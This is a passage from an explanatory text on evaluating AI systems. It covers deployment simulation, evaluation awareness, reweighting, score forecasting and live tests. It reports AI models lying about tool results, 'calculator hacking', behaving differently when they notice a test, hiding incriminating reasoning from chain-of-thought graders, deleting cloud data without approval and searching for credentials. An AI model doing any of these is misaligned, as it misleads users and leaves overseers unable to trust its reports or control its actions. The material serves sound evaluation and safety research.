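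Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out a *chain of thought*, or reasoning text, before replying. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI's employees, and business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the API, which other companies use to build products on the models, were also excluded. The forecasts therefore cover only part of consumer use.

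Privacy measures can also distort the inputs. OpenAI automatically removed identifying information from the conversations before using them. When it applied an early version of the method to GPT-5.5, the simulation showed an increase in fabricated facts. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal details may have produced false positives in this category and may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently.

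### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test was a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as hate and encouraging emotional dependence, and nine mostly covered misaligned behavior, such as lying about the results of a tool. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

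They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first used a formula fitted to past models to convert scores on the Challenging Prompts into rates in real use, and was available for only nine categories. The second assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 12 of the 13 cases that allowed a comparison with difficult prompts (92%), while the difficult prompts were right in 7 (54%). Across all categories, with the same cutoff, the simulation was right 84% of the time. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the prompts therefore gave no direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right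 nine times and the difficult prompts seven times.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. Williams and colleagues measured the error by how many times too high or too low a forecast $p$ was compared with the actual rate $r$:

$$\text{error}=\max\!\left(\frac{p}{r},\ \frac{r}{p}\right)$$

An error of 2 means the forecast was double or half the true rate. Over 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the median error was 1.5, and the correlation between the logarithms of predicted and actual rates was 0.91. These figures make the forecasts look more skillful than they are, because some behaviors are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

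The following are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
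| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation's forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it tripled, and the predicted rate was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit the method's reliability in its current form.

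### The preregistered tests

Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues had committed to a different score for comparing the methods. It is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the actual count is under a forecast. If a behavior occurs in a share $\hat r$ of the sampled replies and the forecast was $p$, the score is

$$L(p)=-\big[\hat r\log p+(1-\hat r)\log(1-p)\big],$$

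and lower is better. This score gives common behaviors more weight. When rates are small, a forecast that is three times too low costs a hundred times as much for a behavior that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs 3 times.

On this score, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. It was better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66, where a value close to zero would have favored the simulation). Its large gain on one common behavior, lying about tools, and its large loss on another, fabricating facts, nearly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

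The simulation did better than the difficult prompts, with a lower score in six of nine categories and a p-value of 0.047. But after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and fixed an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts, so they say this result should not count as confirmation. They also corrected a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate that had made the simulation look better against the no-change assumption. The March forecasts, the only ones registered before release, were not significantly better than either alternative.

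Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation did better where rates changed more. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers most need warning about large changes, but the cutoff favors the simulation, because a no-change forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category that meets it. Developers also can't tell before release which categories will change that much. A large predicted change is a good reason to investigate, but so far it's weak grounds for replacing the old rate with the forecast.

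Williams and colleagues also tested whether their audit could find new kinds of misbehavior. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment. This was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in that ChatGPT traffic, so the test shows success on just one fairly common behavior. For GPT-5.4, they had predicted that no new type would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their audit of about 700,000 conversations after release found none. A behavior occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample. The conclusion depends on the audit detecting any new behavior with at least 10 examples, and one past success is limited evidence that it does. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

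### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running one more simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations that people had started with GPT-5.4 itself. For any category, the ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits in two:

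$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{conversations}}$$

The environment ratio compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, inside and outside the simulation. The conversations ratio keeps the model and the environment fixed and changes only whose conversations the model continues. Errors from the environment and the conversations can offset each other. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations raise it by 50%, the forecast is only 25% too low, so the simulation looks more faithful than it is.

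Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT users, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer has more control over its test software than over how users change. But the four models were closely related and released within about seven months. A model with major new abilities could attract requests that no old log contains.

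Usage also changes while a model is deployed. For the median category, rates varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during these periods. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long window and now think using only the latest traffic might have worked better.

### Simulating tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the system takes actions. Suppose the customer-service company replays a dispute in which the old agent looked up an order and refused a refund. The new agent might issue the refund. If the test connects to the real payment system, the company pays a customer by accident. If it connects to no payment system, the agent gets an error it would rarely see in use and may behave differently.

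OpenAI's solution is a second language model that plays the part of the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. These came from the part of the traffic for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original record of the task, so that if the new model makes the same request as the old one, it gets the same answer;
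- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands;
- a searchable database of past tool requests and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge's accuracy on the cruder simulations suggests that the second result reflects better simulation rather than a poor judge. When GPT-5.4 continued its own recorded tasks in the simulator, its rates of misaligned behavior were also close to the real ones.

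The test covered tasks from one company's staff, and OpenAI could reconstruct the code exactly. It could be considerably harder to recover the state of a customer's account, a delivery firm's tracking page and a payment system at the same past moment.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main study, because the logs are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered people free use of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in exchange for permission to publish their anonymized chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

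Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. They correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a misbehavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are surprisingly good for conversations up to three years old that began with much weaker models. An outside auditor could use WildChat to work out which misbehaviors are common and which are rare, but the forecasts would often be wrong about whether a new model is better than the last.

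Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full chain of thought, which the graders for misaligned behavior rely on. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat might also work less well for other developers' models, since its conversations came from ChatGPT users. It would probably help a company with a specialized product even less, because few public chats resemble the conversations such a product handles, such as an argument about a late delivery.

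### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

Another advantage of real conversations as test inputs is that a model may be less likely to recognize them as a test. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, may change the model's behavior. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would score well and then misbehave in use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They searched the chain of thought for explicit statements that the model was in a test of its alignment. They also searched it for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

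| Measure | Real ChatGPT use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

All three rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. For example, the copy classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same percentage as for real conversations.

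The near-perfect detection of traditional tests is less worrying than the metagaming figures. The separate copy's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". It was also asked directly whether the conversation was a test, and a model that can answer correctly when asked may never consider the matter while working. The metagaming figures come from the model's own reasoning during the task, and metagaming appeared in 62% and 76% of samples in the two groups of alignment tests.

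The simulated conversations were easier to mistake for real ones because everything except the last reply was real. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations with people, so the measurements do not show what happens when a newer model continues an older model's conversations, which is how a developer would use the method before a release.

### Later system cards

OpenAI has kept using deployment simulation since this study. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, called the method experimental and said that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, applied it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, and changed how it calculated the forecasts. It compared simulated rates for both models on GPT-5.5's conversations, instead of comparing Sol's simulated rate with GPT-5.5's actual rate. If the environment halves both simulated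 rates, the ratio between them is still right, but if it affects the two models differently, the ratio is wrong.

OpenAI forecast that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 overall. Only two changes were statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would show a "significant" change by chance. OpenAI also checked the environment by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Some errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be noise.

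The July card did not check the April forecasts against what happened after GPT-5.5's release. OpenAI said that the simulation software had changed too much for a fair comparison. The April card estimated that GPT-5.5 would produce harassing content in 56 of every 100,000 replies, while the July card put Sol at 8.6 per 100,000. Changes in measurement probably explain most of that drop, since the July card found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. A developer that revises its simulation software with every release can complete the fifth step only if it keeps the old version running long enough to score the old forecasts.

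OpenAI partly checked its simulations of coding agents against real use. In simulations of internal Codex use, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. When OpenAI monitored its employees' use of Sol, it saw an increase of similar size. The check was not fully independent, because some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of Sol.

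OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for behavior at this level of severity or worse, and Sol received 73 on the same tasks. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra did worse in one category, searching for credentials. OpenAI treats the results as a signal of risk inside the company and warns that they don't directly measure how Astra will behave for outside users.

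Evaluation awareness makes the comparison harder to interpret. Astra's chain of thought showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Those records came from a mix of models, so the gap doesn't prove that the simulation was recognizable as a test. Astra's chain of thought may just mention tests more often. Apollo Research, an outside firm that tests models for deception, found explicit evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, in scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. The judge distinguishing real tasks from simulated ones picked Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, and OpenAI considers this the better measure of realism.

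OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This answers the objection only for awareness that the models put into words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The graders that count misaligned behavior read this chain of thought, so some of the drop in flags could reflect reasoning that is harder to read.

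## Correcting for differences between the test and later use

A test sample can contain the right kinds of input in the wrong proportions, as the customer-service company's test does with its equal numbers of each request type. If the company knows the real proportions, it can correct the averages with arithmetic.

### Reweighting by type

A plain average over the 900 test requests gives system A a success rate of 72.0% and system B 82.7%. To estimate success in deployment, the company should multiply the success rate on each type by that type's share of real requests. The earlier calculation of A's mean loss, 10.8%, did this for failures, so A's success rate is 89.2%. For B, the calculation is:

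$$\text{B:}\quad 0.70\times90\%+0.25\times88\%+0.05\times70\%=88.5\%$$

B's lead in the test came mostly from disputed requests, where it did 30 points better than A. Disputed requests make up a third of the test but only a twentieth of requests in deployment.

The company has learned that B's 10.7-point lead doesn't carry over to deployment, but it still doesn't know which system would do better there. If we treat the two systems' tests as independent, A's 0.7-point lead has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from B leading by 2.5 points to A leading by 3.9. Both systems ran on the same requests, so comparing them request by request might narrow the interval.

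The same correction works for any difference in frequency. The *importance weight* of an input is how common it is in deployment divided by how common it is in the test sample. If $p_T(x,c)$ is the share of the test sample with input $x$ and conditions $c$, then

$$\mu_D(S)=\sum_{x,c}p_D(x,c)\,\bar m(S,x,c)=\sum_{x,c}p_T(x,c)\,\underbrace{\frac{p_D(x,c)}{p_T(x,c)}}_{w(x,c)}\,\bar m(S,x,c)$$

The second step only multiplies and divides by $p_T$, but it turns an average over deployment into a weighted average over the test sample, which the tester has. With $n$ runs, the estimate is

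$$\hat\mu_w=\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the example, a simple request has a weight of $0.70/0.333=2.1$, a complex one 0.75 and a disputed one 0.15.

Inputs often differ in too many ways to sort into three types. A tester can then train a classifier to guess whether an input came from the test or from deployment, and convert its probabilities into weights:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{deployment}\mid x)}{P(\text{test}\mid x)}\times\frac{n_T}{n_D}$$

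Here $n_T$ and $n_D$ are the numbers of test and deployment inputs used to train the classifier. This method needs a log of recent requests, but nobody has to grade the replies.

### What weighting costs

Weighting makes some runs count for more than others, so the estimate usually has less information behind it than the number of runs suggests. The *effective sample size* measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

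For the company's test, this is $900^2/(300\times(2.1^2+0.75^2+0.15^2))\approx541$. The weighted average is about as precise as a simple average over 541 requests drawn at random from deployment, so the company has in effect given up about 40% of its sample to learn more about disputed requests.

The loss is much worse when a type of request is common in later use but rare in the test. If the 900 test requests had included only 10 simple ones, with the rest split equally between complex and disputed, each simple request would have a weight of 63 and the effective sample size would be about 20.

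This formula is a rule of thumb because it treats scores as equally variable in every type. A succeeds on 96% of simple requests, the most heavily weighted type, so its scores there vary very little, and its weighted average is actually about as precise as an average from 980 random requests. For B, the number is about 600. For a final result, it's better to calculate the standard error from each type's own variance. The effective sample size is more useful as a warning that a few runs dominate the estimate.

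### When the weights are unknown

A type of request that never appears in the test has no importance weight, because its share of the test is zero. Suppose the company starts selling subscriptions, and cancellations become 5% of its requests. Even if nothing else changes, the test only shows that A's success rate will be between 84.7% (if it fails on every cancellation) and 89.7% (if it succeeds on all of them). That range is seven times as wide as the gap between A and B, so the company needs some cancellations in its test.

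The weights also depend on how often each type of request will occur in future, and last month's logs may not predict that well. If disputed requests rose from 5% to 7.2% of the total and the other two types shrank proportionally, A and B would tie. At 10%, B would lead by 0.9 points. A sensible company would therefore calculate the averages for several plausible mixes. If the preferred system differs between mixes, the choice depends on a forecast of what customers will request, and more testing of the systems won't settle it.

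### Differences nobody recorded

Reweighting by type also works only if the requests within each type are as difficult in deployment as in the test. Suppose the simple requests in the test came from customers who typed full sentences on a computer, while most real customers send fragments from a phone. If A's success rate on real simple requests is 90% instead of 96%, its average falls by 4.2 points. The company's estimate would then be wrong even though its weights for the request types were correct.

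*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes two ways weights can miss such a factor. The factor may lie outside the text, like the writer's identity. Or it may be visible to a human reader but lost when software converts the text into the list of numbers that the tester uses to estimate the weights.

They start from a standard method that combines importance weights with a model $g$ that predicts the loss on each input:

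$$\hat L=\mathbb{E}_D[g(x)]+\mathbb{E}_T\big[w(x)\,(\ell-g(x))\big]$$

This averages the predicted losses over deployment inputs, then uses the test runs to correct the predictions. It gives the right answer if either the weights or the predictions are right, but an omitted factor can distort both. Lin and colleagues limit the resulting error:

$$|\text{error}|\le\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

The tester can calculate $\sigma$, the typical gap between predicted and actual losses in the test, and $\nu^2$, the average squared weight, which equals $n/n_{\text{eff}}$ when the weights average 1. The other quantities describe the omitted factors, so the tester has to assume values for them. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in losses that those factors would explain. $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which they would increase the average squared weight, and $\rho$ measures how strongly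 their effects on the losses correlate with their effects on the weights.

If we use each type's success rate as the prediction for system A, $\sigma$ is about 0.38 and $\nu$ is about 1.29. Suppose an unrecorded factor would explain 5% of the remaining variation in success and increase the average squared weight by 5%. In the worst case, where $\rho=1$, the error is $0.05\times0.38\times1.29$, or about 2.5 points. A's success rate could then be between 86.7% and 91.7%, before allowing for sampling error. The gap between A and B may be less sensitive to such a factor, because a factor that makes requests harder for one system will often make them harder for the other.

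Lin and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, using MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The deployment inputs were edited versions of those problems. One set of edits changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning required. The standard adjustment overestimated performance on both sets, especially the second. Lin and colleagues expected that GPT-4.1 had seen the original problems during training, and that weights based on a problem's wording would not fully account for memorized answers.

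As they assumed stronger omitted factors, the bound eventually reached GPT-4.1's true performance. But they knew the true performance, so this doesn't show that a tester without graded answers would choose the right strength. They suggest hiding a factor the tester recorded and measuring its influence. If the company hid the request types, A's estimate would fall from 89.2% to 72.0%, so an unrecorded factor that mattered as much as request type could shift the result by 17 points. There is no safe default strength either. When Lin and colleagues trained models with the bound, the best value of $\rho\,C_Y\,C_D$ was about 0.8 on one dataset and 0.06 on another.

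### Recent scores and pooled scores

A tester who has evaluated a system every month must decide how much weight to give the older results. Thomas and colleagues compared several options using the 19 models and 12 dated datasets described earlier, which include medical papers, patents, court decisions and reports of software vulnerabilities. For each model and dataset, a forecasting method predicted the next score from past scores alone. They ran a similar comparison on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark whose maintainers keep adding problems.

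The table gives the average size of the forecast error in percentage points. Exponential smoothing is a running average in which older scores count less. Chronos-2 is a model trained to forecast many kinds of time series.

| Forecast | Next year | Next month | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
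| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Pooling all past scores, as most benchmarks do, gave the worst forecasts in every column. Methods that took time into account improved the yearly forecasts by only about a point, but that could still change which model a company picked. On a task of sorting research papers into subjects by title, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest pooled average in all 11 years, although Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on was the best model in 10 of them. The average included old results from before Qwen overtook Llama, which kept Llama on top. Across the yearly comparisons, the methods that took time into account roughly halved the number of choices more than two points worse than the best available model.

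However, more accurate score forecasts can still lead to worse choices between models. Last month's score gave better forecasts than the pooled average but led to worse choices. Thomas and colleagues explain this by splitting each forecast error into a part that all models share and a part specific to one model. A month of unusually hard questions lowers every model's score, and a forecast that tracks this becomes more accurate without helping anyone rank the models. Last month's score reduced the average error by 19.8%, but by only 3.3% after the researchers removed the shared part. Chronos-2 kept more of its advantage and did improve monthly choices.

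They recommend that testers keep the dates of their data and either give recent samples more weight or forecast from the sequence of scores. Exponential smoothing is the easiest way to do this:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=a\,m_t+(1-a)\,\hat s_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the latest score, $\hat s_t$ is the previous forecast, and $a$ is between 0 and 1. If the customer-service agent's success rates over four months were 90%, 89%, 88% and 86%, the pooled average would be 88.3% and the latest score 86%. With $a=0.5$ and a starting forecast of 90%, smoothing predicts 87.4%. A larger $a$ follows real changes faster but also picks up more noise, so a company with small monthly tests should choose a lower $a$. To choose between A and B, the company should forecast the gap between them.

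### Changes in what people ask

In most of these datasets, the task stays the same every year and only the material changes. In deployment, the tasks can change too. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They built 192 pairs of training and test data in which the test prompts came from a later period, a different group of users or a different region. They then trained 81 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT's replies to the training prompts.

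Each of these models was compared with a reference model trained on data from the same source as the test prompts. For each pair, another language model, GPT-4o, judged which reply was better on 100 test prompts.

| Difference from the test prompts | Similarity of prompts | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Different user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
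| Different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The similarity score, MAUVE, averaged 0.96 for random samples of the same prompts. Seegmiller and Preum summarize the results as a "73% average loss", meaning that models trained on mismatched prompts lost 73% of the comparisons. This is not a 73% drop in accuracy, since a model can lose most comparisons by giving replies that are only slightly worse.

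A model trained on older prompts lost only slightly more often than it won, though the disadvantage tended to grow with the delay. The results for user groups are harder to interpret, because the models lost twice as often even though the prompts were a little more similar than in the time comparison. One possible reason is that heavy users send the same template repeatedly, so the reference model could have trained on near-copies of the test prompts, although Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates.

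They conclude that companies need to monitor how prompts change. The reference models in their time comparison trained on prompts from all months up to the test month, so the study shows a benefit from adding recent prompts but does not support discarding old ones. Thomas and colleagues also advise against discarding old training data, and their case for favoring recent results is strongest for evaluation. The prompt study measured how much a model gains from training on recent data. The customer-service company would want to know how the score of one unchanged system moves as its users change, which the study did not track.

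### Checks on live traffic

Weights and forecasts rest on assumptions that only later use can confirm. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of how companies build and maintain AI systems, describes the usual ways to check a new system on live traffic.

In a *shadow deployment*, the new system receives a copy of each live request and the company logs its replies, but customers see only the old system's answers. This exposes the new system to the true mix of requests, including types that nobody thought to test, with no risk to customers as long as the company blocks the new system from issuing real refunds. But customers are replying to the old system, so the new system's replies after the first may no longer fit the conversation, as in deployment simulation. A shadow deployment can measure first replies, costs and response times, but often not whether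 the agent would have resolved the request.

In a *gradual release*, or canary release, the new system answers a small share of real customers, and the company increases the share if nothing goes wrong. One percent of the customer-service company's traffic is about 333 requests a day. The measured success rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so a fault that doubled the failure rate would be obvious within a day, but a one-point drop in the success rate would not. If the early customers are volunteers or all live in one region, their results may not hold for other customers.

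A *randomized comparison*, or A/B test, assigns customers to the old or new system by chance. The groups then differ only by luck, including in ways that nobody recorded, so the company doesn't need weights to compare them. Small differences require a lot of traffic, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{\delta^2}$$

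independent requests. For success rates of 89.2% and 88.5%, this is about 32,000 requests per system, or two days of the company's traffic. It would need somewhat more if customers often write in twice, since their requests are not independent. And customers on the losing side of the experiment get worse service while it runs.

### Simulated customers and live experiments

Companies would like to reject bad candidate systems before any customer uses them. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, tested a way to do this at Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil whose AI customer-service agents handle requests about bank cards. In a simulator called Snowglobe, language models played the customers, reacting to what the agent wrote, and made up the replies of the bank's tools. Two of the co-authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

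The first test compared simulated conversations with real ones for four versions of an agent that Nubank had already deployed. For each version, a language model graded 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations on five criteria. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. Five of the six pairs were therefore in the right order, a rank correlation of 0.67, but a random ordering would do at least that well one time in six. A simpler simulator, which prompted one model to play the customer and another to play the tools, ranked the best version last, so the details of the simulation matter.

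The simulated customers also wrote too much. They used 50 words or fewer in only 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real customers. Nubank's experts correctly judged whether a transcript was real in 77 of 100 cases. The simulation's failure rates differed from the real ones by up to 12 points, so Nubank could not have used them as forecasts of live performance. Alcobaça and colleagues say they don't need exact replication because they use the simulator to find differences between candidates large enough to affect a decision.

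They then used it to develop a new agent that handled a wider range of requests. The final version transferred customers to a human unnecessarily in 16.0% of simulated conversations, down from 22.4% for the first version. In a live A/B test against the older agent, the share of sessions completed without a request for human help rose by 4.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 5.7). Nubank's customer satisfaction score, which can range from −100 to 100, rose by 36.7 points.

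The live test is good evidence that the new agent was better than the old one, but weaker evidence for the simulator. The simulation compared different versions of the agent, so the gain could have come from the new agent's broader abilities as much as from the changes that simulation guided.

In a later, more informative experiment, the team screened 29 combinations of models and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. In simulation, the model failed to retrieve the status of a request properly in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model already in use, and the team revised its prompts before the live test. In the live test, completed sessions rose by 8.8 points and satisfaction did not change significantly. But Nubank did not report live results for any candidate that the simulator had rejected, so we don't know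 how many of those were good. The simulation also did not test the bank's real systems, including their delays and the effects of the agent's actions on customers' accounts.

### Comparing many models on live tasks

A/B tests usually compare two systems, but Agent Arena, a public ranking of AI agents, applies the same idea to dozens. As of August 13, the company that runs it had ranked 49 models using about 1.8 million sessions in which people brought their own tasks (Arena, 2026).

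Arena randomly selects components of the agent, including the model that directs it, and records signals such as task success, users' comments and recovery from tool errors. It combines these into a *net improvement* score, which it defines as how much better or worse a model performs than an average model. This design avoids two problems with ordinary usage data. Random selection prevents people with hard tasks from choosing the strongest model. Users also don't learn which model they had, even after they give feedback, so a model's reputation can't directly influence their ratings.

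Random assignment makes the models comparable only at the start of a session. After that, people stay longer with models they like, and later tasks cost more because the agent has to process a longer history. A good model could therefore look expensive because people kept using it. To reduce this bias, Arena counts the cost of only the first three tasks in a session. Some bias may remain, since people can give up on a weak model after one task.

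Arena's results are averages over its own users, so the rankings depend on what those users ask for. Claude Opus 4.7 at its high setting ranked eighth overall but third for general chat. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna ranked more than twenty places lower for chat than for coding. A company with a different mix of tasks would have to reweight the categories. It couldn't use Arena's published shares directly as weights, because one task can belong to several categories. Work accounts for 69.1% of tasks, chat for 39.0% and code for 38.8%, which add up to more than 100%. Every model also runs in Arena's own scaffold. A high rank is a good reason for the customer-service company to try a model, but the company still has to test it with its own tools and refund rules.

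### When to test again

Pan and colleagues advised retesting whatever a changed prompt, tool or policy affects. Alenezi adds data and the operating environment to the things that shape a system's behavior. The world outside can also make an old result obsolete while the system stays exactly as it was. The customer-service company should retest when:

- it changes the model, or its supplier updates the model under the same name;
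- it changes a prompt, a tool, the control code or the documents that the agent consults;
- it moves the model to different software or hardware (Nubank's simulation caught a configuration that could not read the model's requests to use tools);
- it changes its refund rules, since a reply that was correct last month may now be wrong;
- it opens the service to new customers, languages or products;
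- the mix of requests approaches a point where the decision would change, such as disputed requests reaching 7%;
- live success rates, costs or complaints move outside the range that the test predicted.

A change of grader calls for regrading the old runs as well.

Alenezi cites research showing that many practical methods for detecting shifts in data fail without warning, so the company should test its monitor on logs in which it has deliberately changed the mix of requests. It should also retest the AI system on a schedule, because automatic monitoring won't catch everything. The right interval depends on how quickly old scores lose their value. On LiveCodeBench, Thomas and colleagues found that the average error in predicting next month's score rose from 8 points with month-old results to 19 points with year-old ones. On their other datasets, old scores lost their value much more slowly,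 and four years of aging added only about 2.5 points even to the 90th-percentile error.

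## Varying prompts, tools and settings, and repeating runs

Even if the requests in a test match real use perfectly, the score can mislead if the system ran under different conditions. The conditions most likely to matter are:

- the scaffold, including the wording of its instructions;
- the way customers word their requests;
- *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much the model reasons before it replies;
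- *temperature*, a setting for how often the model picks less likely words;
- numerical precision, since companies often store a model's parameters in fewer bits (*quantization*) to save memory;
- the reliability of the tools, such as whether the order database responds in time.

A company controls some test conditions, such as the scaffold and the temperature, and should test the exact values it will deploy. It doesn't control others, such as customers' wording and database failures. The test should include these as often as they occur in use, or measure performance under each condition separately and weight the results by how often each occurs, as with request types. Suppose an agent resolves 90% of requests when the database works and 60% when it fails. If the database fails on 1% of real requests, the average is 89.7%. A tester who makes it fail on 20% of requests, to observe enough failures,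 would get a raw average of 84%.

### Settings that match the claim

The right setting also depends on the claim. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to the models in ChatGPT, the company measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys because these account for the vast majority of usage. It measured capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, at the highest reasoning effort to get an upper bound.

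This is a sensible division, but "most usage" can leave out most of the failures. Suppose 95% of replies use low effort and fail 0.1% of the time, while the other 5% use high effort and fail 3% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.245%, more than double the low-effort rate, and about 60% of the failures happen at high effort. The highest setting also gives an upper bound only for the prompts and tools that OpenAI tried, because a better scaffold might get more out of the same model.

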